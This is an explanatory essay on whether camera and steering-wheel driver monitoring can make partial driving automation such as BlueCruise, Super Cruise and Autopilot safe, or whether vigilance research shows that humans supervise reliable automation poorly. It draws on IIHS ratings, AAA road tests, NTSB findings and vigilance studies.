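# Driver monitoring in automated driving: a solvable engineering problem or a limit of human supervision?

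## Partial automation and how cars watch their drivers

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver remains responsible. The driver supervises by watching the road and the system, and intervenes when needed. The technology combines two older functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets and slows the car behind slower traffic, and lane centering continually adjusts the steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Well-known examples are Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise.

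Drivers do not always perform that task, so most carmakers add a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive and triggers alerts when the driver appears inattentive. The European Union has required distraction warning systems in new car models since 2024. The United States had no comparable performance standard when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Some engineers, regulators and safety researchers expect better monitoring to make partial automation safe. Others doubt that people can reliably supervise a machine that rarely fails, whatever sensors the car has.

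### Who drives and who watches

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the usual vocabulary in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A level describes the role that a design expects of the human, not what the human actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level also applies to the feature in use at the time, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip.

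Partial automation is Level 2. SAE's chart, reproduced in PAVE's educational handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), tells drivers at this level, "You must constantly supervise". *Levels of Automation*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, says, "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its permitted conditions, and the person must be available to take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human driver inside a limited service area.

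The practical difference is whether the driver or the car has to notice trouble. A Level 3 car has to recognise that it is reaching its limits and ask the driver to resume control, which is called a takeover. According to *Guidelines for monitoring degraded driver performance* (Ahlström, De Winkel and colleagues, 2023), from the European research project MEDIATOR, a Level 3 driver who gets a few seconds' notice can rest or do something else, but cannot sleep. Level 4 would allow sleep, provided that the car wakes the driver and checks that he or she is fit to drive before handing back control.

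A Level 2 car owes the driver no such notice. The carmakers' own trade association, in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, describes the Level 2 driver as ready to take control "with or without warning". BlueCruise shows why the last two words matter. In the cars that NTSB investigated, Ford had set the adaptive cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle when the car was travelling above 65 mph, if the sensors had never registered that vehicle as moving. Ford made this choice because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and sudden braking for nothing is itself dangerous. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and might still react, though Ford told investigators that it would not expect a reaction under conditions like those of the two fatal crashes in NTSB's report. A driver who waits for the car to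 ask for help may therefore wait too long. (Level 1 also leaves the watching to the driver, but there the driver still has either the steering or the speed to control.)

Hands-free driving does not change a car's level of automation. Ford lets BlueCruise drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, but they must still watch the road. Hands-free driving does, however, change the evidence the car has about the driver.

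### What the sensors measure

The oldest common method is to measure steering torque. A sensor in the steering system measures twisting force, and software treats the small forces from a resting hand as a sign that someone is holding the wheel. But a relaxed grip may add too little force to register, and a weight hung on the rim can pass for a hand. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, tests for this trick in *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024). Its engineers strap an ankle weight to the wheel while the driver holds a foam block the size of a phone.

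Capacitive sensing can detect a hand on the steering wheel without the driver applying force. The rim contains a conductive layer whose electrical capacitance changes when a hand is close, so the electronics can register a light touch. This gives better evidence of contact, but a driver can still hold the wheel while looking at a phone.

A camera comes closer to what supervision requires. It usually sits on the steering column or the dashboard, next to small infrared lamps that light the driver's face at night. Many suppliers choose light with a wavelength of 940 nanometres, as Ahlström and colleagues explain, because people cannot see it and because sunlight at ground level contains less than half as much of it as of the alternative, 850 nanometres. The software then works through a series of estimates:

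1. It finds the face in the image and locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the mouth.
2. From the arrangement of those landmarks it computes head pose, the direction in which the head is turned and tilted.
3. From the eyes it computes gaze direction, and assigns the gaze to a zone of the cabin. Ford's zones include the windshield, the instrument cluster, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells, and only the windshield counts as attentive.
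4. It measures how far the eyelids are open.

The eyelid measurement is used to calculate a standard index of drowsiness called PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure. PERCLOS is usually defined as the share of time that the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil, measured over a window of a minute or more. A driver whose lids are that low for 9 seconds out of 60 has a PERCLOS of 15%. The window has to be fairly long because one slow blink means little, so the index is better suited to detecting a driver gradually falling asleep than a sudden lapse.

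The camera system in the Fords that NTSB examined monitored drivers only for distraction, not drowsiness. Ford had a separate drowsiness function, but it relied on variations in steering, so it worked only while the driver was steering by hand. Other methods that infer a driver's state from how well the driver holds the lane have the same problem. Once the car is steering, lane position mostly reflects the automation, so the system has to monitor the driver's body instead.

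Everything on this list measures the driver's state indirectly. Ahlström and colleagues class distraction and fatigue as latent states, which software must infer from sensor data because no sensor measures them. An eye tracker records where the eyes point and for how long, but why the driver looked there and how much of the scene they took in remain guesses.

### From an off-road glance to lockout

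Suppose a driver using hands-free BlueCruise looks down at the central screen. This is an off-road glance, a period when the eyes point away from the road ahead. The software places the gaze in the screen's zone, and a timer runs. The alert rule determines whether to alert the driver, based on measured glances or wheel contact, and what resets the timer.

In the version that NTSB describes, a driver who looks away from the road for five seconds straight gets a chime and a warning in the instrument cluster. If the driver is already looking at the instrument cluster, the chime comes three seconds after the visual warning. These attention alerts tell the driver to look at the road. If the driver keeps looking down, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a haptic alert, which the driver can feel. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph when the lane lines are visible and no vehicle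 is ahead, or to a complete stop when it cannot find the lane lines.

The last step is lockout, which bars the driver from using the automation again. IIHS expects the lockout to last for the rest of the drive, the slowdown to begin within 35 seconds of the driver's disengagement, and the car to call for help. In its first results, published in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), only one of 14 systems, from General Motors, met all three requirements. Five systems met two and five met one. The remaining three, two from Genesis and one from Lexus, took no emergency action if the driver ignored repeated warnings. The IIHS engineers observed the slowdowns themselves but relied on the manufacturers to confirm the emergency calls and lockouts.

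A chime can help only if the driver responds. Braking reduces the speed of any collision ahead whether or not the driver responds, but it leaves a slow or stopped car in a live traffic lane. Lockout doesn't address the lapse that has just happened, but it can help for the rest of the trip and perhaps deter future lapses.

### Three questions in one dispute

People who disagree about driver monitoring often conflate three questions: whether the car can detect inattention, whether an alert can restore useful attention, and whether fewer crashes result. Evidence that answers one of these questions may barely help answer the others.

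Detection is the easiest to test, because an engineer can decide in advance what the driver will do and then check the car's response. The IIHS procedures mostly work this way. The test driver covers the camera, drapes cheesecloth over their face, or looks down without moving their head, and the engineers record whether the car issues an alert.

A driver who glances up at a chime has satisfied the timer, but still has to work out what the traffic is doing and whether the car is handling it. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on the design of such systems, argues that an uneventful drive can turn into a fatal crash within "a handful or two of seconds", while a supervisor who has mentally tuned out can need tens of seconds to regain awareness of the situation. The IIHS escalation test measures how persistently the car tries to get the driver's attention. It cannot show how a real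 driver would recover, because the test driver deliberately keeps looking down until the trial ends.

Claims about crashes require another kind of evidence, crash rates per mile or hour driven in each mode. They also depend on what is being compared. IIHS states that there is "no evidence" that partial automation makes driving safer, which is a comparison with ordinary driving. Among people who use partial automation, a good monitoring system could still lead to fewer crashes than a poor one, even if partial automation as a whole brought no benefit.

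A rough calculation shows how the answers combine. If partial automation multiplies a driver's dangerous lapses by *k*, compared with driving by hand without a monitor, the monitor detects a share *d* of them, and alerts restore useful attention in time in a share *r* of those detected, then the remaining lapses, relative to driving by hand, are *k*(1 − *dr*). With invented values of *k* = 2, *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5, the result is 1.1, so a driver whose monitor detects nine lapses in ten still has slightly more uncorrected lapses than one driving by hand. If *r* rises to 0.7, the result falls to 0.74. The formula is not a forecast, because it ignores crashes that the automation prevents and the protection gained by slowing the car. But it shows that outcomes can be poor even when detection is excellent, and that *k*, which depends on human behaviour rather than sensors, matters as much as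 *d* or *r*.

### What "solved" and "fundamental" would mean

Calling the problem "solved" should mean that a buildable system meets a stated level of performance in ordinary use. General assurances that monitoring is improving are not enough. The system has to fit in a production car and give few enough false alarms that drivers keep heeding it. Ordinary use includes night driving, sunglasses, drivers who have owned the car for a year, and drivers who try to cheat the system.

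In the IIHS eye-tracking test, the driver faces forward but looks down at the centre of the steering wheel, and the car must issue an alert within 15 seconds. IIHS runs the test three times and counts the worst result. It tests in good weather and full daylight, on flat, straight roads, with a driver who wears no sunglasses. A car that passes has met a clear standard for detection, but under favourable conditions. It would take further evidence to call even detection solved, and the test does not measure recovery or crashes.

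Calling the problem "fundamental" can mean two things, and much of the apparent disagreement between the camps comes from confusing them. The weaker claim is that no monitor can eliminate the problem, because some lapses will always escape detection or leave too little time for an alert to help. This is probably true, but it is also true of useful safety measures such as seat belts, which do not prevent every road death. The stronger claim is that no monitor can reduce the problem enough, so the remaining risk would be unacceptable with any system someone could build. That would count against selling partial automation in its present form. Someone can accept the weaker claim and still expect engineers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

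The stronger claim needs a definition of "enough". One candidate is a crash rate no higher than the same drivers would have on the same roads without the automation. Regulators have not yet adopted a definition this specific. NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require monitoring systems "capable of minimizing driver disengagement" and lists features they should have, but it does not say how much disengagement would be acceptable.

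IIHS comes closest to treating driver monitoring as a solvable engineering problem. Its president, David Harkey, said of the 2024 ratings that "the fixes are readily available", because at least one system did well in each category. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* leans towards seeing a limit of human supervision, though its argument leaves room for a Level 2 system designed around that limit from the start. NTSB is harder to place because it describes people as poorly suited to monitoring automation, but in the same report treats camera-based monitoring as a mature technology and asks for more of it. Similarly, Ahlström and colleagues call humans poor supervisors and driver monitoring difficult, but still want carmakers to install what exists now, beginning with severe cases such as microsleeps and long glances away from the road.

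## The case that it is an engineering problem

People who expect better monitoring to work argue that carmakers have so far done little to help drivers supervise. They do not usually claim that drivers are good at it. A driver can read a phone for half a minute because the car cannot see their eyes, because the alert rule tolerates it, or because a touch on the wheel cancels the alert. Carmakers sell such designs because few regulators forbid them. Cameras, stricter alert rules and binding specifications would remove these causes.

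*Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (IIHS, 2020) set out an early version of this programme. It called for cars to monitor the driver in several ways at once, using a camera, the driver's steering adjustments and how quickly the driver responds to reminders. If the driver ignored the reminders, the car would pulse the brakes and then slow gradually to a stop. The driver would be locked out of the automated system after such a stop or after too many reminders. No manufacturer did all of this in 2020, and most cars checked only for hands on the wheel.

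In the same document, Harkey, the IIHS president, said that drivers find it harder to stay focused as automation becomes more reliable. So the engineering camp accepts much of its opponents' psychology but disagrees about how much design can compensate. A monitor that reliably cuts a 50-second lapse to 5 seconds may remove most of the danger, even if it can't keep anyone vigilant for an hour at a stretch.

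### Cameras against steering wheels

The clearest demonstration that the choice of sensor matters is AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), a road test by the American motoring club. The cars date from 2020 and 2021, so the numbers describe an earlier generation. Two of them, a Cadillac Escalade with Super Cruise and a Subaru Forester, watched the driver with an infrared camera. A Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3 relied on the steering wheel. (The Tesla had a cabin camera but did not then use it for monitoring.)

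Four AAA researchers drove each car on a California toll road at 63 mph, behind a lead car and with a spotter in the passenger seat. They took their hands off the wheel and looked away from the road for ten minutes at a time. In one exercise they kept their heads up but looked down at the bottom of the wheel, and in another they turned their heads and eyes towards the centre console. At each alert the driver looked up and held the wheel for about five seconds, then let go and looked away again.

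The camera systems gave an alert after 5 to 8 seconds on average, and the steering-wheel systems took about 50 seconds longer. The Tesla consistently took 37 to 39 seconds, while the Hyundai took anywhere from under 20 seconds to about two minutes. Darkness made no notable difference. At 65 mph, a car travels roughly 480 to 760 feet in 5 to 8 seconds, and nearly a mile in the additional 50.

AAA also reports that drivers were "engaged" for about five times as much of the time with the camera systems. This difference follows from the alert timing and is not a separate finding about attention. With an alert after 8 seconds and 5 seconds of prescribed attention, the driver is engaged for 5 seconds in every 13, or 38% of the time. With an alert after 58 seconds, the driver is engaged for 5 seconds in every 63, or 8%. AAA acknowledges this and warns against reading the percentages as a measure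 of real drivers' engagement.

The test's other well-known result comes from runs in which the researchers tried to beat the monitor using only well-timed movements of the hands, head and eyes. The camera systems allowed an average of 135 seconds of disengagement between alerts, and the steering-wheel systems 339 seconds. To hold off a camera for two minutes, the drivers had to keep glancing at the road, so they were not completely unaware of it. They also seem to have improved with practice, and an owner would have months to practise. Three of the four cars allowed longer gaps at night, which AAA attributes to experience rather than darkness.

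A failure of the better systems may be the most useful detail for the engineering argument. In the ordinary runs, the researchers received dozens of alerts in ten minutes from the camera-equipped cars, and the automation stayed available throughout because they obeyed each alert at once. The cameras had detected the inattention, but the alert rule had no penalty for repeated lapses. AAA recommended disabling the automation after too many initial alerts within a set period, and counting alerts is not hard to program.

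This is good evidence about detection but weak evidence about drivers, since four researchers following a script do not become inattentive. Also, nobody measured how much of the traffic they were aware of five seconds after looking up.

### The 2024 ratings

IIHS turned its recommendations into a rating programme in March 2024. Of the first 14 systems, it rated none good, one acceptable (Teammate, in the Lexus LS), two marginal (GM's Super Cruise and one of Nissan's two ProPILOT systems) and 11 poor.

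The rating is based on demerits in seven categories. A system with 9 or fewer demerits is good, 10 to 29 is acceptable, 30 to 49 is marginal, and 50 or more is poor. The table combines the maximum demerits IIHS assigns to each category with a count of the scores it published.

| Category | Demerits for a poor score | Systems rated good, of 14 | Systems rated poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 30 | 0 | 8 |
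| Attention reminders | 30 | 4 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| Automated lane change | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Cruise control restarting after a stop | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Cooperative steering | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Safety features | 50 | 3 | 8 |

A good score for driver monitoring requires the car to track the eyes, the head and the hands. For attention reminders, the car must give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging, and add a third kind or begin slowing down within 20 seconds. Teammate started its alerts after 4 seconds and began slowing the car after 16. One Nissan system narrowly missed the top score because its third kind of alert came at around 21 seconds. Cooperative steering means the driver can steer within the lane without switching the automation off. The safety-features category covers whether the automation will run with the seat belt undone, or with automatic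 emergency braking or lane departure prevention switched off.

That last category is weighted so heavily that a poor score in it makes the overall rating poor, however well the car monitors its driver. The clearest case is Ford's BlueCruise, which has 73 demerits under IIHS's weights, 50 of them for safety features. Without those 50 it would have 23 and an acceptable rating. Both Ford systems had the best driver monitoring in the group, while Super Cruise scored poor for monitoring but was rated higher overall. Some of the 11 poor ratings among the 14 systems therefore came from missing interlocks, which a software update could probably supply, rather than from poor detection of inattention. This favours Harkey's side of the argument.

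A car that follows the driver's gaze well in normal use could also get a low monitoring score. IIHS gives no credit for eye or head tracking unless the car reacts both when someone covers the camera lens and in at least one of two tests where something hides the driver's face. This may be why Super Cruise earned a good score for attention reminders and a poor one for monitoring.

### Can one car combine the best parts?

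Harkey's argument from the best performer in each category holds up fairly well as a claim about components. A car with the best score in every category would have 5 demerits in total, comfortably enough for a good rating. But no such car was in the test, and the weakest category was driver monitoring, which matters most here and where the best score was only acceptable. The Fords reacted at once to a covered lens or face, but they did not notice when the driver's hands were busy with the foam block.

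The Lexus, an existing car, came close to a good rating. Its Teammate system had 21 demerits, 15 of them for monitoring. Ford's level of monitoring would have reduced the total to 11, just short of good, and adding the one emergency measure it lacked would have left 6. It's hard to see a technical reason why a car couldn't have all of these features, since an eye-tracking camera, a seat-belt interlock and a lockout don't interfere with each other.

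Any conflict is more likely to involve the driver's patience. A more sensitive monitor will usually alert more often, sometimes wrongly, and none of the IIHS tests counts alerts given to a driver who is already watching the road. A car that chimed every ten seconds, wherever the driver was looking, would pass the eye-tracking test, but the driver would soon ignore the chimes. In 2020, IIHS also advised carmakers to adopt its recommendations together because adopting only some could make a system more dangerous. Yet its rating adds up demerits as though each safeguard had a separate value. If the 2020 advice is right, success in separate categories is weaker evidence than it seems.

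Even a rating with no demerits would not show that a car has fewer crashes, and IIHS does not derive its weights from crash data. Crashes would fall only if owners also responded to the alerts in time.

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called *vigilance decrement*. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, a University of Washington thesis, reports that an emergency-style warning made drivers respond significantly faster in its driving study. Faster responses are useful, though not necessarily better. The thesis also reviews 52 studies of ways to restore vigilance and concludes that the most sustainable in real use are options such as sleep, breaks and a change of task, which a warning cannot provide.

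IIHS said in 2024 that it expected rapid improvement. As of January 2026, its ratings page still listed the same 14 systems and no re-ratings, so IIHS had not publicly tested that prediction. The systems may have improved anyway. Some manufacturers were already changing their software when the results came out, and the Tesla versions that IIHS tested predate a December 2023 recall. Tesla has since stopped offering Autopilot and sells only the package it calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

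Carmakers also face less commercial pressure to improve driver monitoring than they could. According to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), a car qualifies for the institute's top award on crash tests, headlights and front crash prevention. The award does not require partial automation safeguards.

### The drivers who stayed alert

Lex Fridman argued in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018) that the interaction between driver and car is a problem of robotics, psychology, economics and policy all at once. In 2019 a group he led at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered evidence about owners, rather than the cars and testers discussed so far. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* concluded that the Tesla drivers in its data maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they noticed critical events and judged sensibly when to let the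 car drive and when to take over.

The researchers filmed drivers and the road, and recorded data from the cars. They examined 18,928 times when Autopilot disengaged, and picked out 8,729 "tricky situations" that could in theory have led to a crash. Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged the driver vigilant in every case.

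Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology forum Slashdot, adds that the cars covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. It also breaks down the drivers' responses, though its total of 8,682 is slightly different. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases and reacted promptly in 4.5%. The other 4.9% were classed as "other", and there were no slow or missed responses.

If this result generalised, it would strongly support the engineering view, because Autopilot had only weak monitoring at the time, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does. Edward Niedermeyer, in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, focuses on who took part. Some participants borrowed cars from MIT after a criminal background search, a check of their driving record and more training than a buyer would normally get. Others were Tesla owners who volunteered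 through flyers, forums and word of mouth, and Niedermeyer suspects that fans of the company would drive carefully for a study of its best-known feature. He discloses a history of friction with Fridman, who had blocked him on Twitter. The sample was probably also small. Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* gives 34 owners and 22 cars for an earlier stage of the project.

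Participants also knew about the cameras. Commenting anonymously on Rei's summary, one driver who said they had taken part wrote that they remembered the cameras perhaps 1% of the time. That is some reassurance, but it is only one person's account.

The measurement seems to me a bigger problem than the recruitment.

The reviewers judged timeliness themselves rather than measuring reaction times. They also started from disengagements, so a driver who read a phone for 20 seconds while nothing went wrong was not counted. The data contained no crashes, so the sample excludes the most serious failures of supervision.

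Even with zero failures in 8,729 cases, the usual 95% bound (about 3 divided by the number of cases) allows a failure rate of up to one in 2,900 cases, or one in roughly 37,500 Autopilot miles, if the cases are independent. Someone who drives 4,000 miles a year on Autopilot would cover that distance in a little over nine years. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases come from a limited group of drivers.

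A 2021 paper from the same MIT project modelled glances around 290 driver-initiated disengagements. The car news site InsideEVs reports that drivers looked off the road more and made fewer driving-related glances with Autopilot on. The electric vehicle site Electrek called this a noticeable decrease in attention. Both papers can be right, since a driver may look away more on quiet stretches and look back before anything difficult happens.

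To explain the 2019 result, the researchers suggested that drivers learned Autopilot's limits through use, and that tricky situations were common enough to prevent overreliance, meaning more dependence on the automation than its abilities justify. The figures imply a tricky situation about every 13 Autopilot miles, which gives drivers good reason to keep watching. As Rei's summary points out, better automation could therefore produce worse supervision, so the study is weak evidence that drivers would adequately supervise a car that needs help once in 13,000 miles.

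### Interested parties and missing standards

The study's conclusion spread more widely than its caveats. The abstract refers to "drivers in this dataset", but the headline of Teslarati's *Tesla MIT study concludes that drivers maintain vigilance when using Autopilot* has no such limit. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also cited the result, and Niedermeyer accuses him of quoting it very selectively. Musk has an obvious interest in the matter, which gives more weight to his remark, quoted in The Drive, that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users and that the issue is more one of complacency than of misunderstanding what Autopilot can do.

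Tesla's broader safety statistics deserve the same caution. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* (2026) describes a Reuters investigation, based partly on interviews with 11 traffic-safety researchers, that found deep flaws in the method behind the company's figures for Full Self-Driving. Electrek, which has long criticized those figures, says they are inflated threefold. Even sound figures would measure the car and driver together, not the separate effect of monitoring. Companies that sell monitoring cameras have an interest too, since a rule requiring cameras would enlarge their market.

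Independent standards would reduce the need to trust any of these parties. NTSB has called for them, and Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer crash-testing programme, has set its own thresholds. In 2024 NHTSA funded university research on how well monitoring systems can judge a driver's impairment. IIHS now says on its ratings page that the automation should not work above 80 mph, a condition that was not in its March 2024 protocol.

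Advocates of better specifications have yet to agree on how soon alerts should begin. A car can earn IIHS's top score for attention reminders if its alerts begin within 10 seconds. AAA wants much the same technology, but the camera-equipped cars it tested took 5 to 8 seconds to alert the driver, and it considers even that too long.

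## The case that people cannot supervise reliable automation well

AAA and IIHS disagree about how soon an alert should come, but both assume that a driver who gets one can then supervise. Critics of partial automation doubt this. They argue that people watching for rare events miss more of them the longer they watch, and that reliable automation makes the events that need a person rare. If so, drivers will tend to supervise less well as the automation improves, and an alert that gets them to look at the road may not help much. The earliest evidence for this argument comes from experiments done decades before these cars existed.

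### From radar screens to control rooms

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he built a laboratory version of the job. In his clock test, observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, and had to report each time it made an occasional jump of twice the usual length.

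Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more gradually after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews and similar teams. In many later experiments, at least half of the decline occurred in the first 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes, so a driver could experience the full decline on the way to work.

When detection falls by 10 percentage points, misses can rise by a much larger proportion. If an observer catches 85 of 100 signals at the start and 75 of 100 by the end, misses rise by two-thirds, from 15 to 25.

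In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, applied this research to automated factories and power plants. She pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, including catching the machine's failures. She wrote that it is "impossible for even a highly motivated human being" to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim is stronger than Mackworth's result, since his observers became less accurate but not useless.

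Her other ironies do not depend on the half-hour limit. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who takes over after months of watching may be clumsy just when the plant needs unusual skill. Operators also need time to learn what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, whereas someone who has to step in at once acts on very little information. Automatic control can also compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control.

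Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare, urgent events, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". But an alarm needs a sensor that can recognise the fault. A Level 2 car cannot warn of a stopped truck that it has failed to detect, so the carmaker monitors the driver instead. The resulting alert prompts the driver to look at the road but does not identify the hazard. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response rather than reliance on a person. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said the process should not be built.

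Some of this applies less to cars. Most owners still drive by hand on other roads, which should slow the loss of skill, and stopping a car is often less disruptive than shutting down a chemical plant.

In a 2010 review of research on automation complacency, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people over-rely on automation mainly when another task competes with monitoring for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not prevent it. Mackworth's observers were trying to watch and had nothing else to do, whereas a complacent supervisor turns to something that seems more useful. In a car, this is often a phone, and a camera can usually detect a driver looking down at one. Driver monitoring therefore has better prospects of addressing complacency than the other problems critics raise.

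### Why attention fades, and what an alert could do

Psychologists disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* includes both understimulating tasks and sustained high workload among the proposed causes. The cause matters because the explanations give different reasons to expect alerts to work or fail.

On the depleted-resources account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited capacity for attention faster than the brain can replenish it. If so, an alert can redirect the driver's gaze but can't restore that capacity, and stricter monitoring might deplete it faster by requiring more effort per minute. Drivers would need rest or shorter stretches of automation.

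According to the underload account, drivers supervise automation poorly because they are bored. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, describe a driver on a monotonous highway who has so little to do that arousal falls and performance worsens as a result. They call this state passive fatigue, as distinct from the fatigue of an overloaded driver. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, a simulator study from the Technical University of Munich, starts from the same idea. If the idea is right, an alert might help briefly simply because it is a stimulus, and giving the driver something relevant to do should help for longer. An experiment that recorded brain activity, *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, tentatively supports this.

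Mind-wandering, or thought unrelated to the task, is a third possible explanation. McWilliams and Ward suggest that people may let their minds wander partly to avoid boredom. A well-timed alert could interrupt the thought, but a driver can daydream with both eyes on the road, and a gaze camera would not then trigger an alert.

Missed signals may also have more to do with decisions than with attention. Signal detection theory separates an observer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell a signal from the background, from the *criterion*, the amount of evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* says that in many experiments sensitivity does not fall but the criterion becomes stricter, perhaps because observers learn how rare the signals are. A driver might similarly see a stopped car and wait a little longer for the automation to brake. An alert about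 gaze would not change the driver's expectation that the car will brake, but experience might, since people who first trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare.

Two or three of these accounts could apply to the same drive. None of them implies that alerts are useless, but only the underload account gives much reason to expect a generic chime to help the driver monitor better.

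### Forty minutes in a simulated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the classic decline in vigilance occurs in drivers of automated cars. Participants watched for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. By the end they were detecting 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they were slower to react to the ones they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

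The same group then varied the difficulty. Sixty licensed drivers, about 20 years old on average, rode at 60 mph through simulated fog past vehicles waiting at intersections. A vehicle appeared every two or four seconds and stayed visible for a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out roughly 15 inches into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button in response. The drivers' response to these hazards fell by as much as 21% over the 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019), and the clear drop came between the first ten minutes and the second. Even in the first ten minutes, detection was at best about 88%, according to Rice Magazine.

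Drivers did worse when vehicles came more often or appeared on an unpredictable side of the road. This fits depletion better than boredom, since a bored driver should benefit from having more to inspect. But false alarms also fell during the drive, so detections may have dropped partly because drivers needed stronger evidence before responding.

The hazards in this experiment were far more frequent than those on real roads and much harder to see. A dangerous vehicle appeared every 38 or 75 seconds, depending on the condition. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one automated vehicle on real roads that needed its driver only once in 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph. A real stopped car also usually stays in view for several seconds, while the laboratory hazards were visible for a third of a second. The experiment is therefore good evidence that performance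 can fall with time on watch, but a poor basis for estimating how far it falls on a highway.

The difference in tasks may also explain why the studies disagree about workload. Engagement suffers in both accounts, but McWilliams and Ward found that drivers often report less workload after partial automation than after driving by hand, whereas Greenlee's participants reported a high workload. Those participants had to inspect a vehicle every two seconds, which kept them busier than an empty highway would. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, say that workload can harm vigilance when it is too low or too high.

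McWilliams and Ward's table of 20 papers on the subject shows how little evidence there was from real roads in 2021. Only two of the papers used a real road, and no drive lasted longer than an hour. Nine of the 20 staged a single critical event, which makes it hard to follow how one driver changes over time. McWilliams and Ward also define partial automation broadly, as SAE Levels 1 to 3.

A decline during automated driving would matter less if drivers declined just as much when driving manually. In 2022, Greenlee's group found no change over time in manual drivers, while those using partial automation gave more false alarms and got worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones. The rise in false alarms reverses the 2019 pattern, so the criterion doesn't seem to shift in a consistent direction. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi,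 McDonnell and colleagues, also found a decrement under automation, this time on real roads in production cars, including a Tesla Model 3. However, the study measured it with a detection task added to the drive, and people might neglect an artificial signal sooner than they would a braking truck.

Automated driving can also make people sleepy. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a simulator study in which well-rested people reached medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes of automated driving, while well-rested manual drivers showed almost none in an hour. Among people short of sleep, half of those in the automated car were moderately fatigued after 20 minutes, compared with 45 to 50 minutes for manual drivers. A camera can measure signs of drowsiness such as drooping eyelids, but a well-rested driver whose attention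 has drifted may show none of them.

### Drivers have seconds

Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) made the best-known version of this argument about cars in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, warning that automation might free the driver's hands but "demand more from our minds". Don Norman, a design researcher, had long argued that automation is most dangerous when it can do most of a job but not all of it, and he wrote in a column about the paper that cars had reached exactly that point (Norman, 2016). Supervisors stay busy when a machine fails constantly and aren't needed when it never fails, but a machine between these extremes works well enough that people stop watching it and still fails often enough to hurt them.

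Drivers also have much less margin than supervisors in industry and aviation, who often have minutes to work out what has gone wrong and whose employers train them for it. A driver may have a few seconds and no training beyond that needed for an ordinary licence. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) therefore propose minimum training standards for people who use partially automated cars, which suggests that they do not consider supervision hopeless.

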